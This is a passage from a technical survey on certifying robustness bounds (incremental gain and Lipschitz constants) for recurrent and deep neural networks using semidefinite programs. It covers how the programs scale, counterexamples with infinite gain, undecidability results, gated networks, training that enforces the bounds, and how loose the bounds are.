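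Adding the constraint P ⪯ γ²I to the program gives one number for both kinds of change. The offset is then at most γ²‖Δh_0‖², and the output energy is at most γ² times the combined energy of the inputs and starting state. For the weak-input neuron, the new optimum is γ = 0.59. This one small program covers all lengths and the whole output sequence. The largest value from the N programs of RNN-SDP is 0.51, which is lower because each program bounds only one output.

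A single number gives the same weight to a change of 1 in a hidden state value and a change of 1 in an input, although the two may have quite different typical sizes. An engineer who knows how accurate the state estimate is can keep the two terms separate and insert the size of each.

### How cost grows

General-purpose solvers use interior-point methods, which approach the optimum from inside the feasible set. At each iteration they solve a system of linear equations with about one equation per unknown, whose coefficients form a square table with a row and a column for each unknown. In the fixed-size program, nearly all unknowns are entries of P, so their number grows with the square of the number of neurons. At eight bytes per entry, the full table takes the following amounts of memory.

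| Hidden neurons | Unknowns | Memory for the table |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,151 | 0.2 GB |
| 256 | 33,153 | 8.8 GB |
| 500 | 125,751 | 127 GB |
| 1,000 | 501,501 | 2,012 GB |

Solving dense equations takes time proportional to the cube of the number of equations, which grows with the square of the number of neurons. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the solving time by about 64. Longer sequences do not increase the solving time.

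*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) gives the computational complexity of LipSDP, the corresponding program for feedforward networks, as the fourth power of the number of layers times the fourth power of the number of neurons per layer. Steps take the place of layers in an unrolled program, so doubling either the number of steps or the width multiplies the time by 16. At this rate, solving a program for every length from 1 to 100 takes about 20 times as long as solving only the longest.

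The simplest way to reduce the number of unknowns in the fixed-size program is to make P diagonal. For 100 neurons, this cuts them from 5,151 to 201. The bound stays valid but may be larger, or the program may have no solution. For networks with nonnegative weights and C = I, a diagonal P gives as tight a bound as a full P, as in the two-neuron example.

### Splitting a long program

Fazlyab and colleagues split deep feedforward networks into blocks of five layers, bounded each block separately and multiplied the bounds. This is much faster but less accurate, because the change that one block amplifies most may be one that the previous block cannot produce.

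The program can also be split without changing its optimum. In the matrix for N = 2, the blocks that link Δh_0 to Δh_2 are zero, since each state interacts directly only with its neighbours in time. A matrix with this chain pattern has no positive eigenvalue exactly when it is a sum of smaller matrices with no positive eigenvalue, each involving the variables of a single step. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses this fact to replace the large constraint of LipSDP with many small ones, and reports much faster solutions for deep networks with no loss of accuracy. According to Xu and Sivaranjani, only one setting of the method gives valid bounds, because the others use the false coupled constraints from the original LipSDP.

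Pauli and colleagues get an equivalent split by treating a network's layers as the time steps of a system whose dynamics change at each step. A matrix X_k measures how much a change after layer k can still affect the output, much as the storage function does in a recurrent network. Each layer has its own LMI, which involves only X_{k−1}, X_k and the weights for that layer's activations. They prove that this gives the same optimum as the single large LMI.

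Splitting does not always save time, because it adds the matrices X_k as unknowns. In their tests, the single large LMI was faster for networks with up to eight layers, and the layer-wise version was faster for deeper ones. Blocks of intermediate size were faster still. For a network with 32 layers, blocks of four layers were fastest when each layer had 32 neurons, and blocks of eight were fastest when each had 64. For some of their larger image classifiers, the computation still needed more than the 32 GB of memory on their notebook, so they had to bound parts of the network separately and multiply the bounds.

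We can also use the splitting to find how much a long unrolled program can improve on the fixed-size one. In the version for whole output sequences with a common starting state, each step after splitting satisfies the fixed-size LMI, except that P_{t−1} appears in the top left block and P_t in the middle one, with P_N = 0. Because these inequalities are linear, they still hold when we average them over steps 2 to N. The two averages of P then differ only by P_1/(N − 1), and the average of the Λ_t is again diagonal. If every neuron has at least one nonzero input weight, P_1 cannot grow without limit while the bound stays finite. The difference therefore vanishes as N increases, and the averages approach a solution of the fixed-size LMI.

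The unrolled bounds thus increase with sequence length and converge to the fixed-size bound. Separate weights for each step improve accuracy for short sequences, but for long ones they add computation and almost no accuracy. This applies to bounds on the whole output sequence. For the last output alone, the unrolled bound can stay far below the incremental gain at every length.

### Recursions that need little or no solving

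Xu and Sivaranjani give up the exact optimum to save more time. Their algorithm, ECLipsE, goes through a feedforward network from the first layer to the last, solving a small semidefinite program for each layer's activation weights and looking ahead only to the next layer's weight matrix. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses the same activation weight for all neurons in a layer and computes it with a formula. Both versions always give a valid bound, because their activation weights satisfy the LipSDP condition, but other weights might give a smaller one. The running time of both grows only linearly with depth. For a given depth, it grows with the fourth power of the width for ECLipsE and the third power for ECLipsE-Fast.

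On random networks with 30 layers of 80 neurons, LipSDP with separate neuron weights did not finish within 15 minutes. ECLipsE-Fast took 15.63 seconds for 50 layers of 1,000 neurons. ECLipsE exceeded its 30-minute limit on 50-layer networks once the width reached 300 neurons.

We can adapt this recursion to RNN-SDP by adding the inputs that arrive at each step. Start with S_0 = I and compute, for t = 1, 2, …,

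F_t = W S_{t−1}⁻¹ Wᵀ + U Uᵀ,  S_t = 2Λ_t − Λ_t F_t Λ_t.

For any diagonal Λ_t that keeps S_t positive definite, the squared change in output t is at most the combined energy of the changes in the starting state and the inputs, multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of C S_t⁻¹ Cᵀ. The formula from ECLipsE-Fast sets every diagonal entry of Λ_t to 1/σ_t, where σ_t is the largest eigenvalue of F_t. One pass then bounds every output up to step N without solving N separate programs. For the weak-input neuron, these bounds are exact, starting with 0.51.

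With more neurons, the common weight can make the bound loose. For the two-neuron network with W = (0.5, 2; 0, 0.5), the recursion gives bounds of 2.3, 4.1 and 6.8 for the first three steps and keeps growing by more than 60% per step, while the true value with ReLU activations never exceeds 3.7. Rescaling the second neuron, as in the earlier treatment of this network, brings the norm of W below 1 and stops the growth. Choosing a separate weight for each neuron has the same effect, but finding good weights requires solving a small semidefinite program at each step.

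### First-order methods

Another remedy is to replace the solver. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) remove the matrix constraint from LipSDP and add a penalty to the objective, proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix whenever that eigenvalue is positive. They derive a penalty weight that leaves the optimal bound unchanged. The result is a minimisation over nonnegative numbers, which gradient-type methods can handle using only products of the matrix with vectors, so they never have to store the large table of an interior-point solver. They used the method on networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

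The minimisation can stop at any time, because the minimum of the penalised objective corresponds to a valid bound and so does every higher value. This holds only if the largest eigenvalue is computed accurately. The group suggests the Lanczos algorithm, which approximates that eigenvalue from below, so a rough approximation could make the penalty too small and the bound false. Computing the eigenvalue carefully at the end avoids this.

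Reports of its accuracy conflict. Wang and colleagues say that the method can start from the product of the layer norms and improve on it. Xu and Sivaranjani ran the group's code on random networks and obtained values 10 to 100 times as large as that product, and up to a million times as large for networks with 50 layers. In the 2026 experiments described next, the method gave the tightest Lipschitz estimates whenever it fit in memory. The difference may come from the starting point or the number of iterations.

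### Deep networks in a feedback loop

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, from September 2026, applies several of these remedies to the incremental gain itself. Its tests use a loop made of a linear system, a deep feedforward network and an uncertain component. The loop has memory, like a recurrent network, but each time step passes through many layers. Depth here is the number of layers within one step, so these programs cover sequences of any length.

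The full program contains the weights for all activations and grows with the total number of neurons. The small-gain test described earlier takes much less computation but is less accurate. The paper's method falls between the two in both computation and accuracy. It splits the full LMI exactly into one for the linear system and one for the network, which share three matrices. A fast Lipschitz method such as ECLipsE first chooses the activation weights for all layers but the last. A recursion then eliminates those layers, which leaves an LMI whose size depends only on the linear system and the widths of the last two layers. The algorithm alternates between improving two of the shared matrices and improving the third, for up to ten rounds. If it finds no certificate for a proposed gain, the full program may still have one.

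The first test used a linear system with one state and networks with 50 neurons per layer, and ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The table gives upper bounds on the incremental gain. For the small-gain test and the reduced method, it shows the best variant at each depth.

| Layers | Full program | Small-gain test | Reduced method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.48 | 7.40 | 6.51 |
| 60 | 6.41 | 7.14 | 6.46 |
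| 80 | out of memory | 7.28 | 6.49 |
| 100 | out of memory | 7.35 | 6.49 |
| 5,000 | out of memory | 7.61 | 6.92 |

A version of the full program that exploits the chain pattern gave the same bounds up to 60 layers and also ran out of memory at 80. The reduced method's bounds were within 1% of the full program's up to 60 layers. At 5,000 layers, the first-order method ran out of memory too, and ECLipsE took more than an hour. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) had introduced closed-form relatives of ECLipsE-Fast, which gave the best results at that depth. Because there is no full-program result at 5,000 layers, we can't tell how much accuracy the reduced method lost there.

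With a five-state linear system, the small-gain test did worse. At 20 layers, the full program gave 7.76, the small-gain test 9.82 and the reduced method 7.91. At 5,000 layers, the small-gain test gave 10.29 and the reduced method 7.72. The two methods took about the same time to check a single proposed gain. The published times leave out the search over gains, which adds to the total for both.

The spacecraft docking controller mentioned earlier is a more realistic case, in which a trained tanh network corrects a standard linear controller. The full program gives a bound of 1.15, the reduced method 1.23, and the best small-gain method 1.79, so the reduced method removes almost 90% of the difference between the other two. Its result depends on the Lipschitz method it starts from, and the least favourable one led to 1.48.

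### The largest networks so far

Of these certified systems, the loops with 5,000 layers have the most neurons, at 250,000 each. But their state, including the description of the uncertain component, has only two numbers in the first test and six in the second, so P has at most six rows. In a plain recurrent network, every neuron's output is part of the state, so P has as many rows as there are neurons. Such a network has only one layer, so eliminating layers doesn't help.

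Published results for plain recurrent networks are much more modest. Hamelbeck and Schiffer certified 100 trained tanh networks for up to 100 steps, but do not state how many hidden neurons these had. Vahedi Noori and colleagues bounded the ordinary gain of recurrent networks with two and four neurons. No published work appears to report an incremental-gain certificate for a trained plain recurrent network with thousands of hidden neurons. By the memory estimate above, a 16 GB laptop could handle the fixed-size program with a full P for somewhat more than 256 neurons. Larger networks would need a diagonal or otherwise restricted P, or a first-order method adapted to the gain program.

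## When a trained network has no finite bound

For some networks the solver reports that the fixed-size program is infeasible, and this report doesn't show which of two causes is responsible. The incremental gain may be infinite, so that no finite bound exists. Or the gain may be finite, but the program can't prove it because the slope restriction, a quadratic storage function and a diagonal multiplier together discard too much information.

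### A network that acts as a switch

The network

h_t = tanh(1.5 h_{t−1} + u_t),  y_t = h_t

has an infinite gain. Without input it can rest at zero or at about ±0.86. Near zero, tanh passes changes along almost in full, so a small state grows 1.5-fold per step until it settles near one of the outer two values. The table shows three runs that start at −0.86. Their inputs are zero except for a single pulse at step 1.

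| Step | Output, no pulse | Output, pulse of 1 | Output, pulse of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.86 | −0.28 | 0.61 |
| 2 | −0.86 | −0.40 | 0.72 |
| 3 | −0.86 | −0.53 | 0.80 |
| 10 | −0.86 | −0.86 | 0.86 |

The effect of the smaller pulse fades, but the larger one switches the network permanently. From then on, the outputs of the first and third runs differ by about 1.72, which adds 2.95 to the energy of the output change at every step, while the energy of the input change stays at 4. The amplification in ℓ2 norm is about 8.6 after 100 steps and 86 after 10,000, so no finite γ bounds it.

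Much smaller input changes can have the same effect. An input of 1.29 moves the state from −0.86 to zero, and giving it to both runs adds nothing to the difference between their inputs. Near zero, any difference between their states grows 1.5-fold per step, or about 3,300-fold over 20 steps, as long as it remains small.

Bounds for a fixed sequence length still exist, but they soon give very little information as the length grows. For whole output sequences, the unrolled program returns a bound of about 4,000 for 20 steps and 770 million for 50. Every output lies between −1 and 1, so the change in 20 outputs cannot exceed 2√20, or about 8.9, in norm. A bound of 4,000 improves on this only if the input change is smaller than about 0.002. For 50 steps, the input change would have to be smaller than 0.00000002.

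A network can have an infinite gain even if its state vanishes when the input is zero. One example is the earlier network h_t = ReLU(a h_{t−1} + u_t) with a ≤ −1, where a positive state drops to zero in one step under zero input. With a = −1, a zero initial state, and an input of 10 at the first step and 20 afterwards, the state stays at 10. If the first input is 11 instead, the state alternates between 11 and 9, so a single input change of size 1 changes the output by 1 at every later step. For a < −1 the change grows while the neuron is active, and large enough inputs keep it active for any chosen number of steps.

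### Indefinite memory and finite gain

Some tasks require a network to store a fact indefinitely, such as whether an alarm has ever sounded. Suppose that an input change with energy E sets the stored fact, and that the output differs by at least d at every later step. After T such steps the output change has an energy of at least d²T. An incremental gain of γ therefore allows

T ≤ γ²E / d².

With γ = 100 and E = d = 1, the difference can last for at most 10,000 steps. A network with a finite gain can have a long memory, but it cannot maintain a difference of fixed size forever. A network that correctly performs a task requiring permanent memory must therefore have an infinite gain.

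Looking only at the last output does not help with the tanh switch, because that output's sensitivity, L_t, also grows 1.5-fold per step and is about 3,000 at step 20.

A weaker guarantee that covers all lengths is still possible. Revay and colleagues point out that the contraction rate in their inequality may be set above 1, to describe networks in which differences grow slowly. For the gain, this means dividing the change at step t by ρᵗ, for some ρ > 1, before measuring energies. The slope restriction still holds after this scaling, and the program is the same except that W/ρ replaces W. For the tanh switch and ρ = 2, it returns 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. This bound limits how fast differences can grow, but it gives little weight to late outputs, which are the ones that matter for memory.

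### Infeasible programs and finite gains

The second reason for infeasibility is easiest to see in two networks that differ only in a bias. Let

h¹_t = tanh(u_t),  h²_t = tanh(1.5 h²_{t−1} + 0.5 h¹_{t−1} + b),  y_t = h²_t,

where the superscripts number the two units. With b = 0, the second unit is the tanh switch, and the first unit can push it from one side to the other. With b = 2.5, the bias holds the second unit close to 1, where tanh is almost flat. For runs that start from zero, the incremental gain is then below 0.01, as a calculation further down shows. The program contains W, U and C but not b, so it is identical for the two networks. It must be infeasible for the first, so it is also infeasible for the second.

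A slope limit that is too high has the same effect. A sigmoid neuron with a = 2 has an incremental gain of 0.5, since its slope never exceeds 1/4. The program has no solution for this neuron when it allows slopes up to 1, but it returns 0.5 when β = 1/4.

Solvers often accompany an infeasible result with a certificate of their own. Such a certificate proves that no P and Λ of the required form exist, which is a fact about the program. To prove that the gain is infinite, we need runs of the network. Two comparisons of W with the number 1 settle many cases without a search:

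- If every neuron has its own input and output, and the activation is ReLU or tanh, an eigenvalue of W with size 1 or more proves that the gain is infinite. Suitable inputs keep all activations at or near slope 1, and a change along the corresponding direction never dies out.
- If we replace the entries of W by their absolute values and all eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are smaller than 1 in size, the program has a solution, even with a diagonal P.

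The second comparison works because a linear system with nonnegative weights is stable exactly when its stability can be proved with a diagonal P. *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (2022) uses this fact to relate its matrix inequality to simpler tests for a general class of recurrent networks.

Many trained networks fall between the two. For these, we can feed the same input to the network from many starting states. If the outputs settle at different values, and inputs can bring the network into each of those starting states, the gain is infinite. If the outputs agree, the gain may still be infinite, because another input might separate them, as alternating inputs do in the two-unit ReLU network described earlier.

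### What no algorithm can decide

It is natural to hope for a better test that always separates the two cases. A theorem about a closely related question shows that such hopes can fail. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001), in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, studied networks without input,

h_t = σ(W h_{t−1}),

where σ leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips all others to the nearer of these two values. It satisfies the slope restriction. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every matrix W with rational entries, whether all runs converge to zero.

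The proof constructs networks that simulate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The hidden state encodes the machine's memory, and all runs of the network converge to zero exactly when the machine halts from every configuration. It was already known that no algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it halts from every configuration.

If a network's runs all converge and it is stable near zero, an algorithm can confirm this. It computes the image of the whole cube of possible states after 1, 2, 3, … steps and stops when that image lies strictly inside the cube. For some other networks it never stops, and we cannot know in advance how long to wait. Blondel and colleagues show that for infinitely many n there is a network with n neurons whose runs all eventually reach zero, though some need more than 2ⁿ steps. The same is true with any computable function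 of n in place of 2ⁿ.

Only part of this result carries over to pairs of runs. When the input is fixed at zero, staying at zero is itself a run, so all runs approach each other if and only if every run converges to zero. Whether all runs approach each other under this one input is therefore also undecidable. The result also extends to ReLU networks with biases and twice as many neurons, since σ(v) = ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1) − 1.

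The incremental gain covers all inputs, and there the implication runs in one direction only. Suppose that U and C are identity matrices and the gain is finite. Compare the run that stays at zero with a run that receives the input x at step 1 and nothing afterwards. The second run starts from x, and the finite gain limits the total energy of its outputs, so it must converge to zero. The converse is false. Take

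```
W  =  |  1.2   −1.44  |
      |  1     −1.2   |
```

With zero input, every run of this network reaches zero within three steps. With the constant input (1.44, 4), the second unit receives at least 4 − 1 − 1.2 = 1.8, so its output is 1. That output contributes −1.44 to the first unit, which cancels the first unit's input and leaves h¹_t = σ(1.2 h¹_{t−1}). Any positive h¹ then grows to 1 and any negative h¹ falls to −1. Two runs with h¹ on opposite sides of zero, however close, therefore end up 2 apart and stay there, so the incremental gain is infinite.

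An algorithm that decided whether the gain is finite would return "no" for this W, which gives no information about the network's behaviour without input. Such an algorithm would therefore not contradict the theorem of Blondel and colleagues, which leaves open whether finiteness of the incremental gain is decidable. The theorem does rule out a perfect test for convergence at zero input. Any test that always gives an answer and never approves a network that fails to converge must reject some networks that do converge.

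For symmetric W, Blondel and colleagues show that convergence can be decided by checking the eigenvalues. If all eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value, the norm of W is below 1 and the incremental gain is finite. If any eigenvalue is at least 1 in absolute value, and U and C are identity matrices, small changes around zero persist and the gain is infinite.

### Bounds for a region of states and inputs

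Engineers often know the range of their inputs. Within a limited range, even a network with infinite gain can have a useful bound. To prove one, we first find a region of states that no permitted input can make the network leave. Then we replace the slope limits of 0 and 1 in the program with the limits that hold inside that region, as in the unrolled program.

For the tanh switch, consider states from 0.7 to 1 and inputs between −0.18 and 0.18. The number that enters tanh is at least 1.5 × 0.7 − 0.18 = 0.87, and tanh(0.87) is just above 0.7. The next state is therefore in the region again, and so are all later ones. Above 0.87 the slope of tanh is at most 0.51. This gives an incremental gain of at most

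0.51 / (1 − 1.5 × 0.51) ≈ 2.2

for all runs that start in the region, whatever their length. The permitted range of inputs cannot grow much. A constant input of −0.21 pushes the state out of every region of this kind and eventually switches the network.

The first step is essential because a program with reduced slopes proves only that differences stay small while both runs remain in the region. Small differences do not keep the runs inside it, because both could drift out together.

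Repeating the calculation can shrink the region. In the two-unit network with b = 2.5, all states lie between −1 and 1 after one step, so the second activation receives at least −1.5 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 0.5. Its slope there is at most 0.79, and 1.5 × 0.79 is greater than 1, so this does not yet give a finite bound. But the second state is now at least tanh(0.5) = 0.46, which raises the activation's minimum input to 2.69, where its slope is below 0.019. Runs from the zero state are in this smaller region from the first step on, so their incremental gain is at most 0.5 × 0.019 / (1 − 1.5 × 0.019), or just under 0.01.

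Such large improvements depend on activations that stay away from their steepest part. Hamelbeck and Schiffer used limits of this kind for 100 tanh networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks. Restricting the inputs to the range from −1 to 1 lowered their bounds by only 1.1% on average. The most sensitive inputs were already close to zero, where tanh has slope 1, and they concluded that the improvement in accuracy did not justify giving up a bound that holds for all inputs.

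### LSTM and GRU networks

Many practical recurrent networks contain gates, which control how much of the old state to keep. The two standard designs are the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). A GRU computes

h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ c_t,

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The update gate z_t is a sigmoid of the input and the previous state, so its entries lie between 0 and 1. The candidate c_t is a tanh of the input and a gated copy of the previous state. When an entry of z_t is close to 1, the network keeps that entry of the state almost unchanged.

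The sigmoid and tanh satisfy the slope restriction, but the products do not. If a gate moves from 0.2 to 0.8 while the state stays at h, their product changes by 0.6h. This is a slope of h, which can be negative or larger than 1. Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, explain that gated networks therefore do not fit the standard form, a linear system connected to activations that each act on a single number. They know of no stability proof for gated networks that avoids both overly strict conditions and restrictions on the architecture or its activations.

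Their own solution is to replace the GRU's multiplication with an update that fits the standard form. They report that the new network predicts as accurately as GRU and LSTM models on NASA's CMAPSS benchmark. They then use LMIs to prove that a control loop with this network settles at a single equilibrium, and demonstrate this on a boiler model. The result concerns single runs. The proof's storage function contains integrals of the activation functions, which have no direct counterpart for the difference between two runs, because the change in an activation's output depends on the value of its input as well as the change in that input.

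For unmodified GRUs, Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, restrict the region instead. Each new state is a weighted average of the old state and a number between −1 and 1, so a state that starts in that range stays there. The entries of the inputs must lie in the same range. If the weights also satisfy

‖U_r‖ (‖U_f‖/4 + σ_f) < 1 − ‖U_z‖ (1 + φ_r) / (4(1 − σ_z)),

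then the difference between two runs is at most a decaying effect of their starting states plus a term that depends on the largest input change. Here U_r, U_f and U_z are the recurrent weights of the candidate, of the gate inside it and of the update gate. The norm is the largest sum of absolute values in a row. The numbers σ_f, σ_z and φ_r are upper limits on the two gates and the candidate, computed from the weights, and the 4s come from the slope of the sigmoid.

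Bonassi and colleagues warn that the more general version of this condition, which covers runs that start outside the range, may be very conservative. Even the version above becomes strict when a gate can hold the state almost fixed. With ‖U_z‖ = 0.2 and φ_r = 0.9, the right side falls from 0.525 at σ_z = 0.8 to 0.05 at σ_z = 0.9. A GRU gets its long memory from gates close to 1, so the condition excludes many networks with the long memory that people use gates to achieve.

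Similar conditions exist for LSTMs. In addition to its hidden state, an LSTM carries a cell state, which can grow well beyond 1 if the forget gate stays close to 1. In *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) shrink the region step by step, much as in the two-unit example. Hidden states lie between −1 and 1, so they compute the largest values the gates can take within that range, use these to derive smaller limits on the states, and repeat. Each layer gets a 2-by-2 matrix that describes how differences in its cell and hidden states can grow, and the network is incrementally stable if all eigenvalues of these matrices have magnitude below 1. Without any shrinking, the condition is the same as in earlier work. Each repetition makes it easier to satisfy or leaves it unchanged.

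Yoshihara and colleagues use the same matrices to compute a recovery time, which is an upper limit on how many steps the output takes to return to within a chosen distance of its normal course after a disturbed input becomes normal again. Neither the recovery time nor the GRU condition requires a semidefinite program.

No published work appears to use a semidefinite program to bound the incremental gain of a standard LSTM or GRU. In principle it is possible within a region. The small-gain version of the LMI in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* needs only a Lipschitz bound for the nonlinear part, and on a bounded region a product has one. Another route is to write the product as a difference of squares,

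z h = ((z + h)² − (z − h)²) / 4,

since the slope of a square is limited on a bounded range. The slopes of the two squares can be negative and the program would treat them as unrelated, so the resulting bounds could be very loose, or the program could again be infeasible.

### Training networks that have a bound

We can avoid infeasible programs by making the inequality part of the training, most simply as a penalty. Hamelbeck and Schiffer added a steep penalty whenever the norm of W exceeded 1 and did not stop training until the norm was below 1. Bonassi and colleagues turned their GRU condition into a similar penalty. A penalty alone does not guarantee that the inequality holds, so the finished network must also be tested.

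*A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* keeps the LMI satisfied throughout training. The training objective includes a barrier term that grows without limit as the weights approach the edge of the permitted set, and the algorithm shortens any step that would cross that edge. The resulting models are called Robust RNNs.

The experiment used a simulated chain of four masses joined by nonlinear springs and dampers. The networks had to predict the position of the last mass from the force on the first. All models had 10 hidden states and trained on 100 sequences of 1,000 steps. Revay, Wang and Manchester then used gradient ascent to search for the pair of inputs with the largest amplification. On inputs like those in training, the Robust RNN without a prescribed γ was about as accurate as an LSTM, but the largest amplification found was much smaller. When the forces were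 weaker or stronger than in training, errors rose quickly for the LSTM and the ordinary network and more slowly for the stable models. The guarantee made training slower. *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* reports 37.6 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 18.7 for the LSTM and 10.1 for the ordinary network.

Revay and colleagues removed the need for a barrier in recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs). In these networks, the activations within one step may also depend on one another, so each step requires solving an equation. An acyclic version, the aREN, orders the activations so that each depends only on earlier ones. The training method uses the fact that XᵀX + εI is positive definite for any matrix X and any ε > 0. Training adjusts X and some other free parameters, and a formula turns them into weights that satisfy the LMI. Every choice of these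 parameters gives a network with the prescribed bound, so training can use ordinary gradient descent without constraints.

Their main test used the F-16 vibration measurements from seven experiments with 73,728 samples each, four for training and three for testing. All models had about 118,000 parameters, which allowed 340 neurons for the ordinary network, 170 for the LSTM, and 75 states with 150 activations for the RENs. The table compares the prescribed bound with the largest amplification that gradient ascent found. The error is the norm of the prediction error as a percentage of the norm of the measured signal.

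| Prescribed γ | aREN: largest found | aREN: error | REN: largest found | REN: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% | 9.1 | 30.3% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% | 17.1 | 26.8% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 21.8% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% | 44.6 | 19.9% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% | 57.9 | 19.3% |
| none (contracting only) | 91.0 | 16.2% | 85.3 | 16.8% |

A tighter bound reduces accuracy. Prescribing a bound of γ = 40 lowers the amplification found in the aREN by a factor of 2.5 but raises the error from 16.2% to 20.1%. At γ = 10, the error is almost twice as large as without a bound.

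In a separate comparison, Revay and colleagues applied worst-case input changes with a norm below 0.05 to four models. The two unconstrained models, an ordinary network and an LSTM, had amplifications of 980 and 290, while two RENs with prescribed bounds had 37 and 8.6. The 980 is probably for the ordinary network, because RENs typically had about a tenth of the ordinary network's sensitivity on this benchmark. On a second benchmark, predicting the output voltage of a system with strong internal noise, they had about a hundredth. The unconstrained models' higher sensitivity did not bring better predictions, since the least restricted RENs had slightly smaller errors than the LSTM. The figures of 980 and 290 are only lower bounds on the two models' sensitivity, and the experiment gives no upper bounds.

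The extra flexibility of RENs over Robust RNNs also reduced error. When contraction was the only requirement, the aREN's error was 16%, compared with 24% for the Robust RNN.

Training that enforces semidefinite constraints also produces a P and Λ that satisfy them, so a program with matching constraints is feasible. Solving that program with the weights fixed may give a bound below the γ prescribed in training. If the network was trained only to be contracting, the program gives a finite bound even though training did not prescribe one.

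More recent work extends the idea to gated networks. Yoshihara and colleagues train LSTMs using their limit on the recovery time, and guaranteeing a shorter recovery reduces accuracy. None of these methods can produce a network that stores a fact forever, because the inequality excludes switches along with every other source of infinite gain.

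## How loose the bounds are

The looseness of a certified bound is its ratio to the true incremental gain, so a looseness of 1 means that the bound is exact. We rarely know the true gain of a trained network. We usually have only a lower bound on it, the largest amplification that a search has found. Dividing the certified bound by this value overstates the looseness whenever the search has missed the worst case.

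A simulation can make an exact bound look loose, as a one-state, continuous-time example from Waitman and colleagues shows. The state decays at a rate κ(x), whose slope is 1 for small and large states and 1/10 in between. Their method bounds the incremental gain by 10. In a simulation, they added a slow sine wave to a constant input and found an amplification of 8.9, which is smaller than the bound by a factor of 1.12. The bound is exact because, where the slope is 1/10, a small constant change to the input eventually changes the state by ten times as much, so slower sine waves bring the amplification as close to 10 as we like.

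Searching over sequences that are too short also makes a bound look looser than it is. For the one-neuron network with a = 0.99, the bound of 100 is exact, but even a perfect search over 100-step sequences finds a gain of only 44.5.

Comparing two upper bounds gives a minimum for the looseness of the larger one. For the spacecraft docking controller in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, the full program bounds the true gain at 1.15, so the small-gain bounds, the smallest of which is 1.79, are loose by a factor of at least 1.56. The looseness of the 1.15 bound is unknown because the comparison includes no lower bounds.

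### Searching for large amplifications

The simplest search draws random pairs of inputs and keeps the largest ratio of output change to input change. It gets worse as sequences get longer. One example is the one-neuron network with a = 0.5, when the neuron stays active and only the last output counts. Over ten steps, the best of ten million random input changes typically comes within 2% of the true sensitivity. Over a hundred steps it reaches only about half, because most of the energy in a random change is in early inputs that have almost no effect on the last output.

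Gradient ascent adjusts both input sequences to increase the ratio. It can stop at a local maximum, so people repeat it from several starting points and keep the best result.

For any single run, the largest factor by which the matrix of derivatives J can stretch a vector is a lower bound on the incremental gain, and power iteration finds this factor more reliably. We multiply an input change by J and then by Jᵀ, rescale the result to length 1, and repeat. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, showed how to do this without storing the matrix by using automatic differentiation, the standard tool for computing gradients in training. For a recurrent network, each repetition takes one forward and one backward pass through the sequence, much like a training step.

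With a = 0.5, an active neuron and two steps, J has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). If we start from a change in the first input only, the stretching factors are 1.118, 1.249, 1.276 and 1.280, and they converge to 1.281. Each of these numbers is a valid lower bound, so we can stop at any time.

Power iteration finds the worst change around one run, but we still have to choose the run. With tanh, gradient ascent can improve that choice. With ReLU, J stays the same until a neuron switches on or off, so the gradient is zero and can't guide the search. Scaman and Virmaux used a grid search as their baseline for networks with up to five inputs. A recurrent network with three inputs per step has six by the second step.

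### Slopes that no run produces

The program loses accuracy in two stages. First it replaces the activation slopes that occur in actual runs with all slopes between 0 and 1, chosen freely for every neuron and step. Call the largest gain under this freedom the free-slope maximum. Then it bounds this maximum using one storage function and one multiplier. Therefore

true gain ≤ free-slope maximum ≤ certified bound.

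A two-neuron ReLU network shows how much the first stage can lose:

h¹_t = ReLU(a y_{t−1} + u_t),  h²_t = ReLU(−a y_{t−1} − u_t),  y_t = h¹_t − h²_t.

The first neuron handles positive values and the second handles negative ones. Since ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) = v, the output follows y_t = a y_{t−1} + u_t exactly. For a between 0 and 1, the true gain is 1/(1 − a).

The two neurons are never active together, but the program allows both slopes to be 1 at once. The output change then follows Δy_t = 2a Δy_{t−1} + 2Δu_t, with a gain of 2/(1 − 2a) for a < 1/2. The formula based on matrix norms gives the same value, so the program returns exactly this gain.

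| a | True gain | Certified bound | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 1.82 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | none | – |

In a network without memory (a = 0), the looseness would be 2. Recurrence loosens the bound further because the same error enters again at every step.

A better multiplier would not tighten the bound here. If we add a bias of 1 to both neurons, both are active near zero and the true gain is 2/(1 − 2a). The program does not include the biases, so its bound must hold for the networks with and without them. For a = 0.4 the bound is 10, which equals the true gain of the network with biases but is six times that of the network without them.

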